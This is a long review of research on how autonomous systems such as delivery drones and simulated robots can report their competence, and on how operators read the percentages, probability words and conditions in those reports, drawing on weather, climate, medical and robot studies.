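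For example, suppose a delivery robot comes to a closed door. A request for approval takes a minute of someone's time, and opening the door for the robot takes five. If the person approves 90 percent of requests, asking takes 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5 minutes of her time on average, much less than the five minutes it takes to call her over every time. If she approves only 10 percent, asking takes 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 minutes, and the robot should call her straight away.

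Basich and colleagues define a system's competence in a situation as the level of autonomy with the lowest cost, given how its human supervisor responds. This differs from the usual meaning of competence, because the same robot at the same door counts as less competent if its supervisor is more cautious. They note that the definition applies to the robot and the supervisor together.

The person's responses can also reveal conditions that the designers left out. Suppose the robot's software represents only whether a door is open or closed, and its supervisor approves half its requests to open closed doors, so her decisions look random. If the robot then takes door size into account, it may find that she approves every light door and refuses every heavy one. The method looks for situations where the responses are unpredictable, tests other features the sensors can measure, and adds one if it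 makes the responses substantially easier to predict. Unlike a topic in MindfuL, the new condition already has a name, because designers have defined what each sensor measures.

In their simulation, a robot delivered packages around a campus with doors and crosswalks. It started with too few features, and a simulated supervisor gave a random response 5 percent of the time. The researchers also added decoys to make the task harder. In one building, for example, a door's color always matched its size. When the routes varied, the robot that could add features learned to use the best level of autonomy in nearly every situation, while one that couldn't improved by only a few percentage points. The robot that could add features also needed fewer responses from its supervisor.

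On a fixed route, the robot never learned which features mattered at crosswalks, because it used only one crosswalk and had nothing to compare it with. Any of these methods would probably have the same problem. A drone that always flies in a light westerly wind cannot learn how the wind affects its performance, so designers may have to vary the conditions before they can rely on a system's list of what matters.

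When a robot requests help, its supervisor doesn't have to interpret a forecast, but she still has to know when to approve a request. Basich and colleagues assume that she understands the robot well enough to stop it from attempting anything it can't do. Many operators lack this knowledge, which is why they would need a competency statement. A supervisor who approves every request out of habit would teach the robot that it can open heavy doors alone.

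Basich and colleagues acknowledge the problem and are looking at ways for a person to signal that she isn't sure. Designers can also set limits on autonomy that the robot may not exceed, whatever it learns from her. Another remedy would be to combine the two approaches, so that each request comes with a short statement that gives the supervisor a reason to refuse, such as "Should I open this heavy door? I have opened 2 of 9 like it."

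## How do people read the numbers, words and conditions?

An accurate competency statement can still mislead an operator who takes it to mean something else. Much of the evidence on how this happens comes from weather forecasts, climate reports and medicine, where experts have long had to explain uncertain predictions. Two experiments used autonomous systems. One tested whether people could check a robot's rules, and the other tested whether drivers of a car understood what they were supposed to do.

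### Ninety percent of what?

A report that a self-driving car is "90 percent accurate" doesn't specify what the percentage refers to. It could mean that the car identifies 90 percent of the objects it encounters, completes 90 percent of its drives, or needs no help for 90 percent of each drive. If a statement doesn't give the reference class, which is the set of cases the percentage is based on, readers have to supply their own.

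In autumn 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in public places in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means (*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, 2005). People chose the best and the worst of three interpretations: that it will rain in 30 percent of the region, for 30 percent of the time, or on 30 percent of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last of these, that when the weather is like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10.

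When asked what a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow means, about two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' meaning, that it rains on 30 percent of days like tomorrow. Only a fifth to a third of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens did. In all four European cities, the most popular choice was that it would rain 30 percent of the time, and people rated the correct answer as the least appropriate. One person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd". When people explained the forecast in their own words, several thought it meant that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain.

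Most people could correctly restate a 30% chance of rain as 3 in 10, or as odds of 7 to 3 against rain. Their mistake was about what the number referred to, so an operator who can repeat a percentage correctly may still have misunderstood the forecast.

How common the mistake is may depend partly on how researchers ask. In a 1980 study that Gigerenzer and colleagues discuss, Murphy and colleagues asked 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, mostly college students, to choose among four meanings of a chance of rain. Only 3 percent chose the share of the time it would rain, and 3 percent chose the share of the area, possibly because the other two options were longer and more carefully worded. In a later American study, however, many people took a 20 percent chance of rain to mean 20 percent of the area or of the time, according to the psychologist Susan Joslyn in the University of Washington's *People's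 misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009). Her group questioned 450 college students, and she estimated that only about half the population knows the correct meaning, according to Begley's *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy*.

Seeing such forecasts every day doesn't seem to teach people much about them. Dutch forecasts had included chances of rain since 1975, while the Greek mass media didn't report them, but the correct meaning wasn't the majority choice in either Amsterdam or Athens. People who had been exposed to these forecasts for more of their lives did slightly better (a correlation of 0.2).

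The participants in these studies weren't reading about robots, so applying the results to competency statements is an inference. It is a reasonable one because "a 60 percent chance of delivery on time", like a rain forecast, gives a percentage without specifying what it is a percentage of. Suppose a dispatcher loads ten boxes of medicine onto one drone, and the clinic needs at least five of them tonight. If she thinks the statement means that 60 percent of the boxes will arrive on time, she will expect six and conclude that the clinic will have enough. But the boxes travel together, so there is a 40 percent chance that none of them will arrive on time.

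A misunderstanding doesn't always lead to a bad decision. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before people took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56 percent for those who understood the forecast, 54 percent for those who thought the percentage referred to time and 51 percent for those who thought it referred to area, so the confusion would rarely have changed the decision. It matters more in a case like the dispatcher's, where one interpretation allows for total failure and the other rules it out.

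### Counting cases instead of giving a chance

Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend always stating the reference class. Their suggested forecast adds that the percentage doesn't refer to how long, where or how much it will rain, and that some rain falls in 3 out of 10 cases when meteorologists make this prediction. They did not test this wording in their survey.

In one reported case, a psychiatrist used to tell patients that they had a 30 to 50 percent chance of a sexual problem if they took Prozac, an antidepressant. Many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30 to 50 percent of their sexual encounters. He later told patients that three to five out of every 10 people he prescribed the drug to had such problems, and this seemed to put them more at ease. The story shows how a doctor and a patient can supply different reference classes, in this case patients and sexual encounters.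 It is weaker evidence that patients understood the new wording, because they could have been at ease without understanding it.

The new wording both replaced a percentage with a count and named the people being counted. A percentage can name them too, as in "Between 30 and 50 percent of my patients have this problem". A count alone may not help, since "a 3 in 10 chance of rain tomorrow" leaves the reference class (what is being counted) as unclear as "30 percent" does. Researchers call wording such as "3 out of 10 patients" a frequency format. Its main advantage may be that it is awkward to write without saying what the 10 are.

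For the delivery drone, "of 100 trips like tonight's, about 60 arrive on time" would make clear that the forecast counts trips, not boxes. If the forecast comes from a simulator, the statement should refer to simulated trips, because an operator would otherwise assume that real drones had flown the trips.

An explanation also has to be consistent. The Dutch meteorological institute's website explained its rain percentages partly as how certain the forecaster was and partly as how many regions would get rain. Robert Mureau, who worked there, told Gigerenzer and colleagues that the institute had not been very clear about its definitions. He said that when it asked people, including meteorologists, what the forecasts meant, the confusion was striking.

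### What readers take "likely" to mean

A designer might avoid percentages and have the drone report that success is "likely". The most extensive evidence on such words comes from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate research. The IPCC uses a fixed scale on which "very likely" means a probability above 90 percent and "unlikely" means one below 33 percent.

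Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability it was meant to convey, and the lowest and highest values that would fit. Some volunteers saw only the probability words, some could also open the official scale, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each word. The table gives the median estimates.

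| Term | Official meaning | Estimate without numbers in the sentence | Estimate with a range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no numbers, readers took the extreme terms to be much milder than intended. The median interpretation was the same for "very unlikely" as for "unlikely", and a quarter of readers thought "very likely" could mean less than 70 percent. An operator who made the same mistake would overestimate a drone's chance of success when it reported "very unlikely" and underestimate it when it reported "very likely".

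Printing a range beside the word reduced the share of estimates outside the official range from 53 to 41 percent. Letting readers open the official scale helped much less. Explaining labels in a manual may also help less than printing the range beside them, since an operator would have to find the key and apply it correctly every time.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes a survey in which the same pattern appeared, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. One group had the official scale available, and the other saw the range beside each word. Showing the range beside the word raised correct interpretations from 19 to 37 percent for "very likely" and from 16 to 32 percent for "very unlikely". The gains for the two milder terms were smaller. Overall, correct interpretations rose from 27 to 40 percent, according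 to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*.

These are useful improvements, but most answers were still wrong even when the correct range was in the sentence. One likely reason is that the official ranges don't match ordinary usage. Budescu and his coauthors derived another set of ranges based on how Americans said they used the words. About 40 percent of British and Australian readers' interpretations fell within these ranges, compared with 26 percent for the IPCC's. A designer who wants to use labels should find out what operators already mean by them before assigning numbers.

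Organizations also define the same words differently. On NATO's scale for intelligence reports, "likely" covers 60 to 90 percent. A drone with a 62 percent chance of success would be "likely" to succeed on that scale but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. An operator used to one scale could easily misread a system that used the other.

### Is the word needed at all?

A probability word may be unnecessary when a numerical range is given. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested this with 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. Participants read a fictional intelligence forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. The forecast used a word from the NATO scale, the word with its numerical range, or the range alone. Participants' interpretations agreed better with the scale when the forecast included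 the range, and adding the word to the range did not improve agreement.

This result has a limitation that also applies to the climate studies. The forecast stayed on the screen while participants estimated the probability the analyst had in mind, so those who saw a range could answer correctly by copying a number from it. The experiment shows that numbers convey a probability more reliably than words do, but it does not show that readers know what the probability refers to.

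A word can even make a number harder to interpret. Mandel and Irwin describe a study by Knapp and colleagues (2016) in which people read about the risks of a cancer treatment. Some saw a word such as "common" with a number such as "up to 1 in 10", and others saw only the number. Both groups overestimated the risks, but those who saw the word did so far more. A drone's designer should therefore not assume that adding "likely" to "60 percent" is harmless.

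The wording of a forecast can also affect how people judge the evidence behind it. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared negative terms such as "unlikely" with positive terms of equivalent probability, such as "a small probability", in eight experiments with 4,150 participants. People thought that outcomes described with negative terms had less scientific agreement and less evidence behind them. The effect was weaker when the predicted values were higher than people expected.

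A robot's forecast doesn't involve scientific agreement, so the result may not apply to it. But the result suggests that if a drone reports that success is "unlikely", the operator may suspect that the forecast rests on little evidence, even when the drone has a long record of failing in rain. Giving the number of past trips separately would make this mistake less likely.

The widths of the ranges matter too. In the 2009 experiment, Budescu and colleagues gave some readers narrow ranges and others wide ones. For "very likely", readers of the narrow ranges thought the authors' meaning could vary by 11 percentage points, while readers of the wide ranges thought it could vary by 23. An operator would therefore probably notice the difference between "50 to 70 percent" and "30 to 90 percent", but she might think the drone's performance varies between those limits from night to night. A short explanation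 such as "we have too few trips to be more exact" would address this.

### What does "bad confidence" describe?

The labels in robot studies raise a further problem, because a reader may not know which quantity they describe. In the experiment by Conlon and colleagues with a simulated robot on a grid, the possible reports ranged from "very bad" to "very good" confidence in navigating to the goal. A participant who read that the robot had "bad confidence" could have understood it in at least three ways:

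- The robot will probably not reach the goal.
- The robot may well reach the goal, but a failure would be costly.
- The robot is bad at judging its own ability, so its confidence means little.

The score behind the label combined the chance of failure with how bad failure would be, although the wording referred only to the goal. The wording alone also didn't show how good the robot's self-assessment was. To imitate a robot that judges itself poorly, Conlon and colleagues gave some participants labels that the software had picked at random, so the robot could report "very good confidence" before a task that it was almost certain to fail.

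The researchers described the labels to participants before the tasks and quizzed them briefly on the instructions, which is more help than many operators would get. They then measured how well the tasks went and how much participants trusted the robot. They did not report asking participants what they thought each label meant, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the three interpretations was most common.

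*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* suggests labels that sound more like probabilities, from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely". It gives no numerical ranges for them, and its experiments used raw scores and involved no human readers. An operator who knows the NATO scale would take "highly likely" to mean a chance above 90 percent. But the underlying score isn't a probability, so the label could change from "highly likely" to "likely" even if the chance of success stayed the same.

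These problems would mostly disappear if a statement described each quantity separately. For the drone, it could give the share of similar trips that succeed, how bad a failure would be, and how many trips the estimate is based on. The event also has to be clear. Budescu and colleagues found that readers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a four-meter rise in sea level. The sentences differed in other ways, but the researchers suspected that the first one's vagueness contributed, and they advised authors to define events as precisely as possible. A drone's "safe delivery" is similarly vague unless the operator knows whether a late or damaged box counts.

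### Can people check a list of conditions?

An operator can compare the wind or the weight of a box with a stated limit, so conditions may look easier to understand than probabilities. Judging whether a list of conditions is sufficient is harder, because she has to consider whether the system could fail in any situation that satisfies the list.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested a closely related skill at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defense research center. They used formal specifications, logical formulas that set limits on what a robot may do and when. Many researchers describe such formulas as easy for people to interpret. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims, and none had tested them on anyone other than the authors.

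The experiment used a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team's robots had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who did not move. After instructions and practice questions with feedback, each of the 62 participants judged 30 specifications. For each one, they chose one of three answers: every plan that follows the rules wins, no plan can follow the rules, or some plans follow the rules and still lose.

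In an invented example, the rules require a robot to stay at least two squares from every red player and to reach the flag within 20 moves. This specification is invalid because it doesn't require the robot to bring the flag home, so the robot could follow the rules and still fail to win. The flaw is hard to notice because it is easy to imagine a robot that follows the rules and wins.

Participants were right 45 percent of the time on average. Half the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent. Participants tended to judge specifications valid, so they were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped after finding one winning plan, without looking for losing ones.

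Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees, which are diagrams of branching conditions. Most preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy. Since the English version required no knowledge of the symbols, this suggests that the main difficulty was working out what the rules allowed. Designers can't tell whether users understand a statement by asking whether they find it clear.

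Participants were only very slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 who were familiar with formal methods did somewhat better than the others but were highly confident whether or not they were right.

Using a competency statement is usually easier than this test was. An operator who sees "void if the wind passes 20 km/h" only has to check the wind. But the result is a good reason not to make operators responsible for finding gaps in the list of conditions. Suppose a drone's conditions are wind below 20 km/h, a box of no more than 2 kg and visibility of at least 1 km. An operator who pictures an ordinary flight will find them sensible, and may not think of a calm, clear night when ice forms on the propellers.

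Real statements could also be longer. Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rules in the experiment were at most a paragraph long, much shorter than those of any real system. In the experiment, length and complexity had no significant effect on accuracy, although participants tended to make more errors on more complex specifications.

Siu and colleagues suggest showing people examples of what a robot might do under the rules, and asking them to choose the valid specification from several instead of judging one alone. Another group's data offer some support for using examples. Students and researchers who already knew a similar logic did better when they only had to decide whether one run satisfied a formula. But they also had more training and only two possible answers, so the single run may not explain the better results. A drone's designer could show a flight that meets all the conditions and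 still fails, such as the one with ice on its propellers.

### Names and reminders in cars

Drivers of partly automated cars need to know what the system can do and what they still have to do themselves. In *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, Czupi and Shi (2025) tested whether clearer displays help. Their 37 participants were colleagues at Germany's federal highway research institute who worked outside its automotive division.

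Each participant watched short videos of the displays for seven systems, which ranged from adaptive cruise control to fully autonomous driving. One group saw descriptive names, such as "Assisted Mode" and "Automated Mode", and, for most systems, a reminder of the driver's responsibilities, such as "Please supervise and correct". The other group saw names in the style of car advertising, such as "Premium Cruise" and "Ultimate Pilot", and no reminders. Both groups saw the same icons.

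| Measure | Names and reminders | Marketing-style names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about their own role | 73% | 50% |
| Correct about who does the driving | 68% | 53% |
| Correct about how they may behave | 68% | 51% |
| Correct about which activities they may do | 53% | 44% |
| Put all system names in order of automation | 6 of 19 people | 0 of 18 people |

All the differences except the one for activities were statistically significant. The advantage was especially clear for a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. Czupi and Shi suggest that drivers find this combination counterintuitive because a car that steers itself appears to need no supervision.

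The study can't show whether the names or the reminders made the difference, because one group had both and the other had neither. More than half of those who saw the reminders said they had used them to answer. The descriptive names were in German and the others in English, so language may have contributed too. All participants had first read the institute's general explanation of driver roles, which most car buyers would not have done.

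Participants who saw the better displays were still wrong about their own role in about a quarter of their answers, and about permitted activities, such as taking a nap or watching a film, in nearly half. They answered more questions correctly than the other group but were hardly more certain of their answers.

A driver needs to know both what the system can do and what her own duties are, and neither kind of information can replace the other. Czupi and Shi describe an experiment by Tinga and colleagues (2022) that compared two car displays. One used emoticons to show how reliable the automation was, and participants found it easier to use and understand. The other showed what drivers had to do or were allowed to do, and gave them a clearer idea of which activities were permitted. Similarly, an operator who reads that a drone has a 60 percent chance of success still doesn't know whether she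 has to watch the flight.

### Would a picture work better?

A graph could show more of the forecast than a single number. For the delivery drone, a screen might show 100 dots, one for each trip like tonight's. Sixty would be grouped as "on time", 38 as "late or turned back" and 2 as "box lost". This would show the reference class and separate the rare, serious failure from the common, mild one. Arranging dots in a row by arrival time could also show whether late trips are usually five minutes late or an hour late.

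These advantages follow from what the graph contains, but operators could still misread it, for example by taking the dots for the route or for boxes. Gigerenzer and colleagues mention a Berlin newspaper that showed the daily chance of rain on a picture of a dial without explaining what the chance referred to, so the reference class was as unclear as it would have been with a number alone.

The studies of autonomous systems tested different kinds of pictures. Siu and colleagues used decision trees to represent rules, and the trees were no better than text. Some participants found them the easiest format and others the hardest. Emoticons did well in Tinga and colleagues' experiment, but a driver can't tell from a smiling face whether the chance of success is 80 or 95 percent. Neither result shows how an operator would read a graph of possible outcomes.

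### Do experts and trained operators read them better?

Skill with numbers and experience can help readers. Mandel and Irwin cite earlier research in which people who were better with numbers followed an official scale of probability words more closely. Siu and colleagues cite experiments by Vinter and others in which computer scientists trained in a formal language sometimes used everyday shortcuts instead of logic. Their years of experience predicted their accuracy better than the type of training did. Short courses helped them read the notation but not interpret it correctly.

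This suggests that a trained drone operator could know what each symbol on her screen stands for and still misjudge what a statement implies. But it is uncertain how far the comparison holds, because none of the studies described here tested trained robot operators. A dispatcher who sends out drones every evening finds out which ones arrive, and she may learn what a forecast of 60 percent means in practice. The participants in the capture-the-flag experiment were new to the task, and Siu and colleagues point out that real users would have some idea of how often a system works.

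### Choosing the words

The evidence supports several choices of wording, though some of it comes from outside robotics.

| Choice | Main evidence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Name the cases that a percentage counts | People supplied different reference classes for the same forecast | Weather and medicine |
| Use numbers for probabilities | Numbers conveyed the intended probability better than words | Climate and intelligence reports |
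| If there is a label, print its range beside it | A separate key helped less | Climate reports |
| Tell operators what they have to do | People who saw descriptive names and reminders understood their role better | Driving displays |
| Don't rely on operators to find gaps in the conditions | People approved rules that allowed failure | A simulated robot game |

In the weak statement rewritten earlier, the drone's first line was "Rain tonight: about a 60 percent chance of delivery on time. You asked for 90." These choices would change it to something like:

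"With rain tonight, about 60 of 100 trips like this one arrive on time. You asked for at least 90. If you send the drone, it would be wise to have a car ready."

The new version makes clear that the forecast is a count of trips and what the dispatcher would have to do. It is also longer, which may outweigh these benefits for someone with only seconds to decide.

"60 of 100 trips" and "60 percent of trips" both name the reference class, and the evidence here doesn't favor either. It also doesn't show whether a graph of outcomes would be clearer than a sentence, or whether "a small chance of success" would make operators take a robot's evidence more seriously than "unlikely to succeed". A designer could compare such versions by asking operators to predict the results of the next ten trips, which would reveal misunderstandings that asking whether a statement is clear would miss.

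## Do operators decide better when a robot reports its competence?

In two online experiments with simulated robots, people got better results when the robot reported its competence. There is much less evidence that the reports changed how much people trusted the robot, and very little evidence from real robots.

### Sending the truck or canceling the run

Brett Israelsen tested competency reports on the doughnut truck for his 2019 doctoral dissertation at the University of Colorado Boulder. He recruited 255 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. Each participant saw 30 maps, with the truck, the gang and the destination in new positions each time, and chose whether to send the truck or cancel the run. McGinley and Ahmed explain that the choice was this simple so that people without technical training could understand the task and fewer other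 things would affect their trust in the truck.

Some participants saw only the map. Others also saw a rating of the likely outcome, a rating of the truck's planner, or both. Software calculated these ratings as scores, called outcome assessment and solver quality, and translated them into words. Even participants who saw only the map could guess that a truck starting next to the gang was in trouble.

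Participants gained 1 point for each successful delivery, lost 1 point each time the gang caught the truck, and lost a quarter point for each run they canceled. Israelsen expected the reports to raise people's scores, increase their trust and speed up their decisions.

### When is it worth sending the truck?

Suppose the truck has a chance *p* of getting through. Sending it earns, on average,

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

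Canceling always loses 0.25, so sending the truck is better whenever 2*p* − 1 is above −0.25, or *p* is above 37.5 percent. A participant should therefore send a truck whose chance of success is between 37.5 and 50 percent, even though it will probably be caught.

Suppose the truck has an 80 percent chance of success on 10 of the maps, 45 percent on another 10, and 10 percent on the rest. The table gives the average results of four ways to decide.

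| Rule | Deliveries | Captures | Canceled runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel every run | 0 | 0 | 30 | −7.5 |
| Send every truck | 13.5 | 16.5 | 0 | −3 |
| Send if success is more likely than not | 8 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| Send if success is likelier than 37.5 percent | 12.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 |

The third rule seems sensible, but it gives up 1.5 points by canceling the runs with a 45 percent chance. A participant who read that the truck had "low confidence" in such a run would probably cancel it too. Even if the label were accurate and she understood it correctly, she couldn't work out from it whether to cancel the run.

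The right decision also changes with the stakes. If participants lost 2 points for a capture instead of 1, the truck would need a 58 percent chance of success to be worth sending, and the right decision for the same label on the same map would be reversed. Showing a percentage next to the break-even point would avoid this problem, but Israelsen's participants had to work out from the scoring rules or from experience how good a rating had to be to justify sending the truck.

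### One report or two?

According to McGinley and Ahmed's summary of the results, showing people either or both reports had a strong positive effect on the total score, a weaker positive effect on trust and a negligible effect on decision time. Reading the reports therefore didn't noticeably slow people down, but it didn't speed them up either, although Israelsen had expected it to.

Israelsen and colleagues describe the same study differently, saying that people who saw both reports did significantly better than the other groups and trusted the truck slightly more. Both accounts could be true if each report helped and the two together helped most. But Israelsen and colleagues' account would also be true if one of the reports had no effect by itself. Neither summary gives the groups' average scores, which would show how much each report contributed.

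This matters to a designer with room for only one line on the screen. The outcome rating should be more useful for deciding whether to send the truck, because only that rating describes how the run is likely to end. If the planner's rating raised scores by itself, one possible reason is that the planner did worst on the maps where the gang was most likely to catch the truck. Another is that people became more careful after any poor rating, whatever it described.

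The two summaries also use different measures of success. McGinley and Ahmed refer to the total score, while Israelsen and colleagues say that people with both reports completed more deliveries on average. The total score is the better measure of decisions because it includes the captures. In the table above, sending every truck produces the most deliveries but the second-worst score.

Israelsen and colleagues take the small increase in trust as a sign that people's expectations matched the truck's abilities reasonably well, rather than as a superficial effect of the mere presence of a report. This is possible, but the increase would also be small if the reports hardly affected trust. An average rating of the truck can't show whether people trusted it more on easy maps than on hard ones. The 30 decisions are better evidence, because people had to rely on the truck on the right maps to get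 a high score.

### Driving a robot across a dark map

In the truck study, participants could only accept or refuse. In the 2022 grid experiment by Conlon and colleagues, the 155 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, could let the simulated robot drive itself, drive it with arrow buttons, switch between the two at any time or abort the run. Debris pushed the robot off course only when it was driving itself, but a crater ended the run in either mode.

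The map showed the robot and its goal, but everything else was dark until the robot came close enough to sense it. When there was a report, it was a single sentence above the map with one of the five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". An informed label came from simulations of the actual layout, including the craters the participant couldn't see, so it was also an indirect warning about the terrain. That was useful even to someone who planned to drive by hand. A rough map of the craters might have helped as much or more, but the experiment didn't include one.

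Conlon and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to a type of report and a type of robot:

- **Informed or random reports.** An informed report used the calculated label. A random one used any of the five labels with equal probability.
- **Good or erratic driving.** A good robot followed the best policy the software could compute. At each step, an erratic one had a 50 percent chance of picking a direction at random. Since one random direction in four is the right one, it took the best action about 62.5 percent of the time.

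Participants didn't know which type they had, and everyone had practiced with a good robot. Each person also did some tasks without any report.

The informed reports may have been less accurate for the erratic robots. Conlon and colleagues say they calculated the labels by simulating the normal policy, and they don't mention a separate calculation for robots that ignored that policy half the time. If they didn't do one, the reports overstated the erratic robots' competence, and the experiment might underestimate how much accurate reports can help.

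### What the bonus rewarded

The researchers paid a bonus based on points. Participants started each task with 5 points, and lost all 5 if the robot fell into a crater, 3 if they aborted the run, and 0.1 for every move they made by hand. They lost no points for moves the robot made on its own. The score for a task couldn't go below zero.

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| The robot reaches the goal by itself | 5 |
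| It reaches the goal after 10 moves by hand | 4 |
| It reaches the goal after 30 moves by hand | 2 |
| The participant aborts before anyone moves | 2 |
| The robot falls into a crater | 0 |

The grid was about 30 squares long, so driving by hand from one end to the other earned no more than aborting immediately. If the operator could only abort for 2 points or leave the robot to drive for a possible 5, aborting was better when the robot's chance of success was below 40 percent. The best approach was often to let the robot drive but steer by hand for a few moves near a crater.

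Participants could use this approach without a report because nearby craters appeared on the map and they could watch the robot without neglecting anything else. Most operators don't have this advantage. A dispatcher with six drones in the air can't watch all of them, so a report showing which one to watch might help her more than it helped these participants.

### Fewer failures, more aborted runs

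Participants had significantly fewer failures with informed reports than with no reports. Conlon and colleagues report an effect size of 0.22 on Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). However, the chi-squared value of 19.8 and the 904 tasks they report give a V of about 0.15. By a common rule of thumb, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one.

These numbers can be roughly converted to failure rates by assuming that every task either succeeded or failed, that 20 percent failed overall, and that half came with reports. A V of 0.22 would then mean that about 29 percent of tasks failed without reports and 11 percent with them. For a V of 0.15, the rates would be about 26 and 14 percent. Either would be a useful improvement from one sentence on a screen. Whether the robot drove well or erratically made more difference, with a V of 0.35.

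Participants aborted more runs when the robot gave a report. Conlon and colleagues suggest that participants took the report as a sign of how hard the task was. Under the bonus rules, aborting a run that the robot would have failed gains 2 points, while aborting one that it would have completed by itself loses 3. The extra aborts therefore improve the score only if more than 60 percent of those runs would have failed.

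The average bonus would show whether participants met this condition, but Conlon and colleagues don't report it. The fall in failures doesn't show whether they did, because an operator can avoid every failure by aborting every run. Outside the experiment, the answer also depends on the job, because a team surveying rocks can call the robot home and come back tomorrow, but a team looking for an injured hiker may not be able to wait.

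Another problem is that the statistical test appears to treat every task as independent, although 155 people did the experiment's 1,237 tasks, about eight each. Careful people are likely to do better than careless ones on most of their tasks, so eight tasks from one person provide less information than one task from each of eight people.

The result would probably remain statistically significant after a rough correction for correlation between each person's results. The comparison between informed reports and no reports used 904 tasks, or about six per person. If the correlation between one person's results on different tasks was 0.2, the effective number of tasks would be about half that. The p-value would rise from below 0.0001 to about 0.007, still well below the usual threshold of 0.05. It would exceed 0.05 only if the correlation was above about 0.46. A better analysis would compare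 each person's results with and without a report, which is possible for everyone who saw informed reports because they also did tasks without one.

### People followed random reports too

Conlon and colleagues measured reliance with the control proportion, which runs from −1 when the participant makes all the moves to +1 when the robot does. Participants drove significantly more when the label was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "fair", "good" or "very good". The researchers report no significant differences within either group, so participants may have treated the five labels as two.

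The same pattern held for informed reports alone, which suggests that the labels led people to take over on harder layouts. This second comparison doesn't include "fair", apparently because no layout received that label. Participants with informed reports therefore had little practice with borderline cases, which are the hardest to decide.

The random reports show a weakness in using reliance to judge a report, because participants tended to follow the label whether or not it was accurate. With five equally likely labels, a robot with random reports would report "fair" or better confidence on 60 percent of the hard layouts. It would also report "bad" or "very bad" confidence on 40 percent of the easy ones, and the participant could lose points by driving unnecessarily. In both cases the participant's reliance would match the report but not the robot's ability.

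Participants had little chance to discover that a report was worthless. They did about four tasks with reports, and one failure after a "good" label is weak evidence. Someone who used the same robot for months might learn to ignore its reports.

Conlon and colleagues left the random reports out of their test of task outcomes. The published tests compare informed reports only with no reports, so they can't separate the effect of a report's content from the effect of receiving any report. Comparing informed reports with random ones would help. If random reports reduced failures just as much, people might simply be more careful when they see any message about the robot's confidence. If random reports increased failures, a badly calibrated report could be worse than no report.

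### What the control proportion can and can't measure

The control proportion usefully records what people do, but counting moves can distort it. Suppose a participant drives 10 squares and leaves the other 20 to the robot. A good robot covers them in 20 moves, so the control proportion is (20 − 10) / 30, or 0.33. An erratic robot might need 40 moves, which gives (40 − 10) / 50, or 0.6. The participant made the same decision in both cases but seems to have relied much more on the worse robot.

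Aborted runs can be even more misleading. If the robot makes five moves and the participant then aborts because she no longer trusts it, the control proportion is +1, the highest possible. It is also +1 if the robot drives straight into a crater before she can react.

These distortions probably don't explain the main result, the shift toward driving by hand. On hard layouts, debris makes the robot wander and people abort early, and both tend to raise the control proportion. Yet control proportions were lower when informed reports warned participants of a hard layout, so the shift may be larger than it appears.

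Even a perfect measure of how much participants drove wouldn't show whether they drove at the right times. A participant who took over on open ground and let the robot drive between the craters would have the same control proportion as one who did the reverse. Conlon and colleagues recorded where each move took place, so it should be possible to check the timing from their data. They also note that the measure assumes the robot's ability stays fixed during a task, which wouldn't be true of a drone flying into worsening weather.

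People still let the robot do some of the driving when it reported low competence, though much less often. Conlon and colleagues suggest investigating whether people are biased toward automation. The bonus is a simpler explanation, because people lost points for every move they made by hand but not for the robot's moves.

### Trust hardly changed

After each group of tasks, participants rated the robot's reliability and capability in a questionnaire. Both ratings were slightly higher with informed reports than with no reports, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.06 for capability and 0.25 for reliability). Both were about one standard deviation higher when the robot drove well than when it drove erratically, which means a randomly chosen rating of a good robot would be higher than one of an erratic robot about three times in four. People seem to have judged the robot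 mainly by watching it drive.

The evidence that reports have an effect is probably weaker than the p-values suggest. The 155 participants each completed two questionnaires, which should give about 310 ratings on each scale. But the tests of driving quality have more than 1,000 degrees of freedom, which normally reflects the number of separate ratings. The analysis therefore seems to have counted each rating about four times, once for every task in the group. If so, correcting this would raise the p-values for reports to about 0.22 for capability and 0.37 for reliability. The difference between good and erratic driving would remain significant after the same correction.

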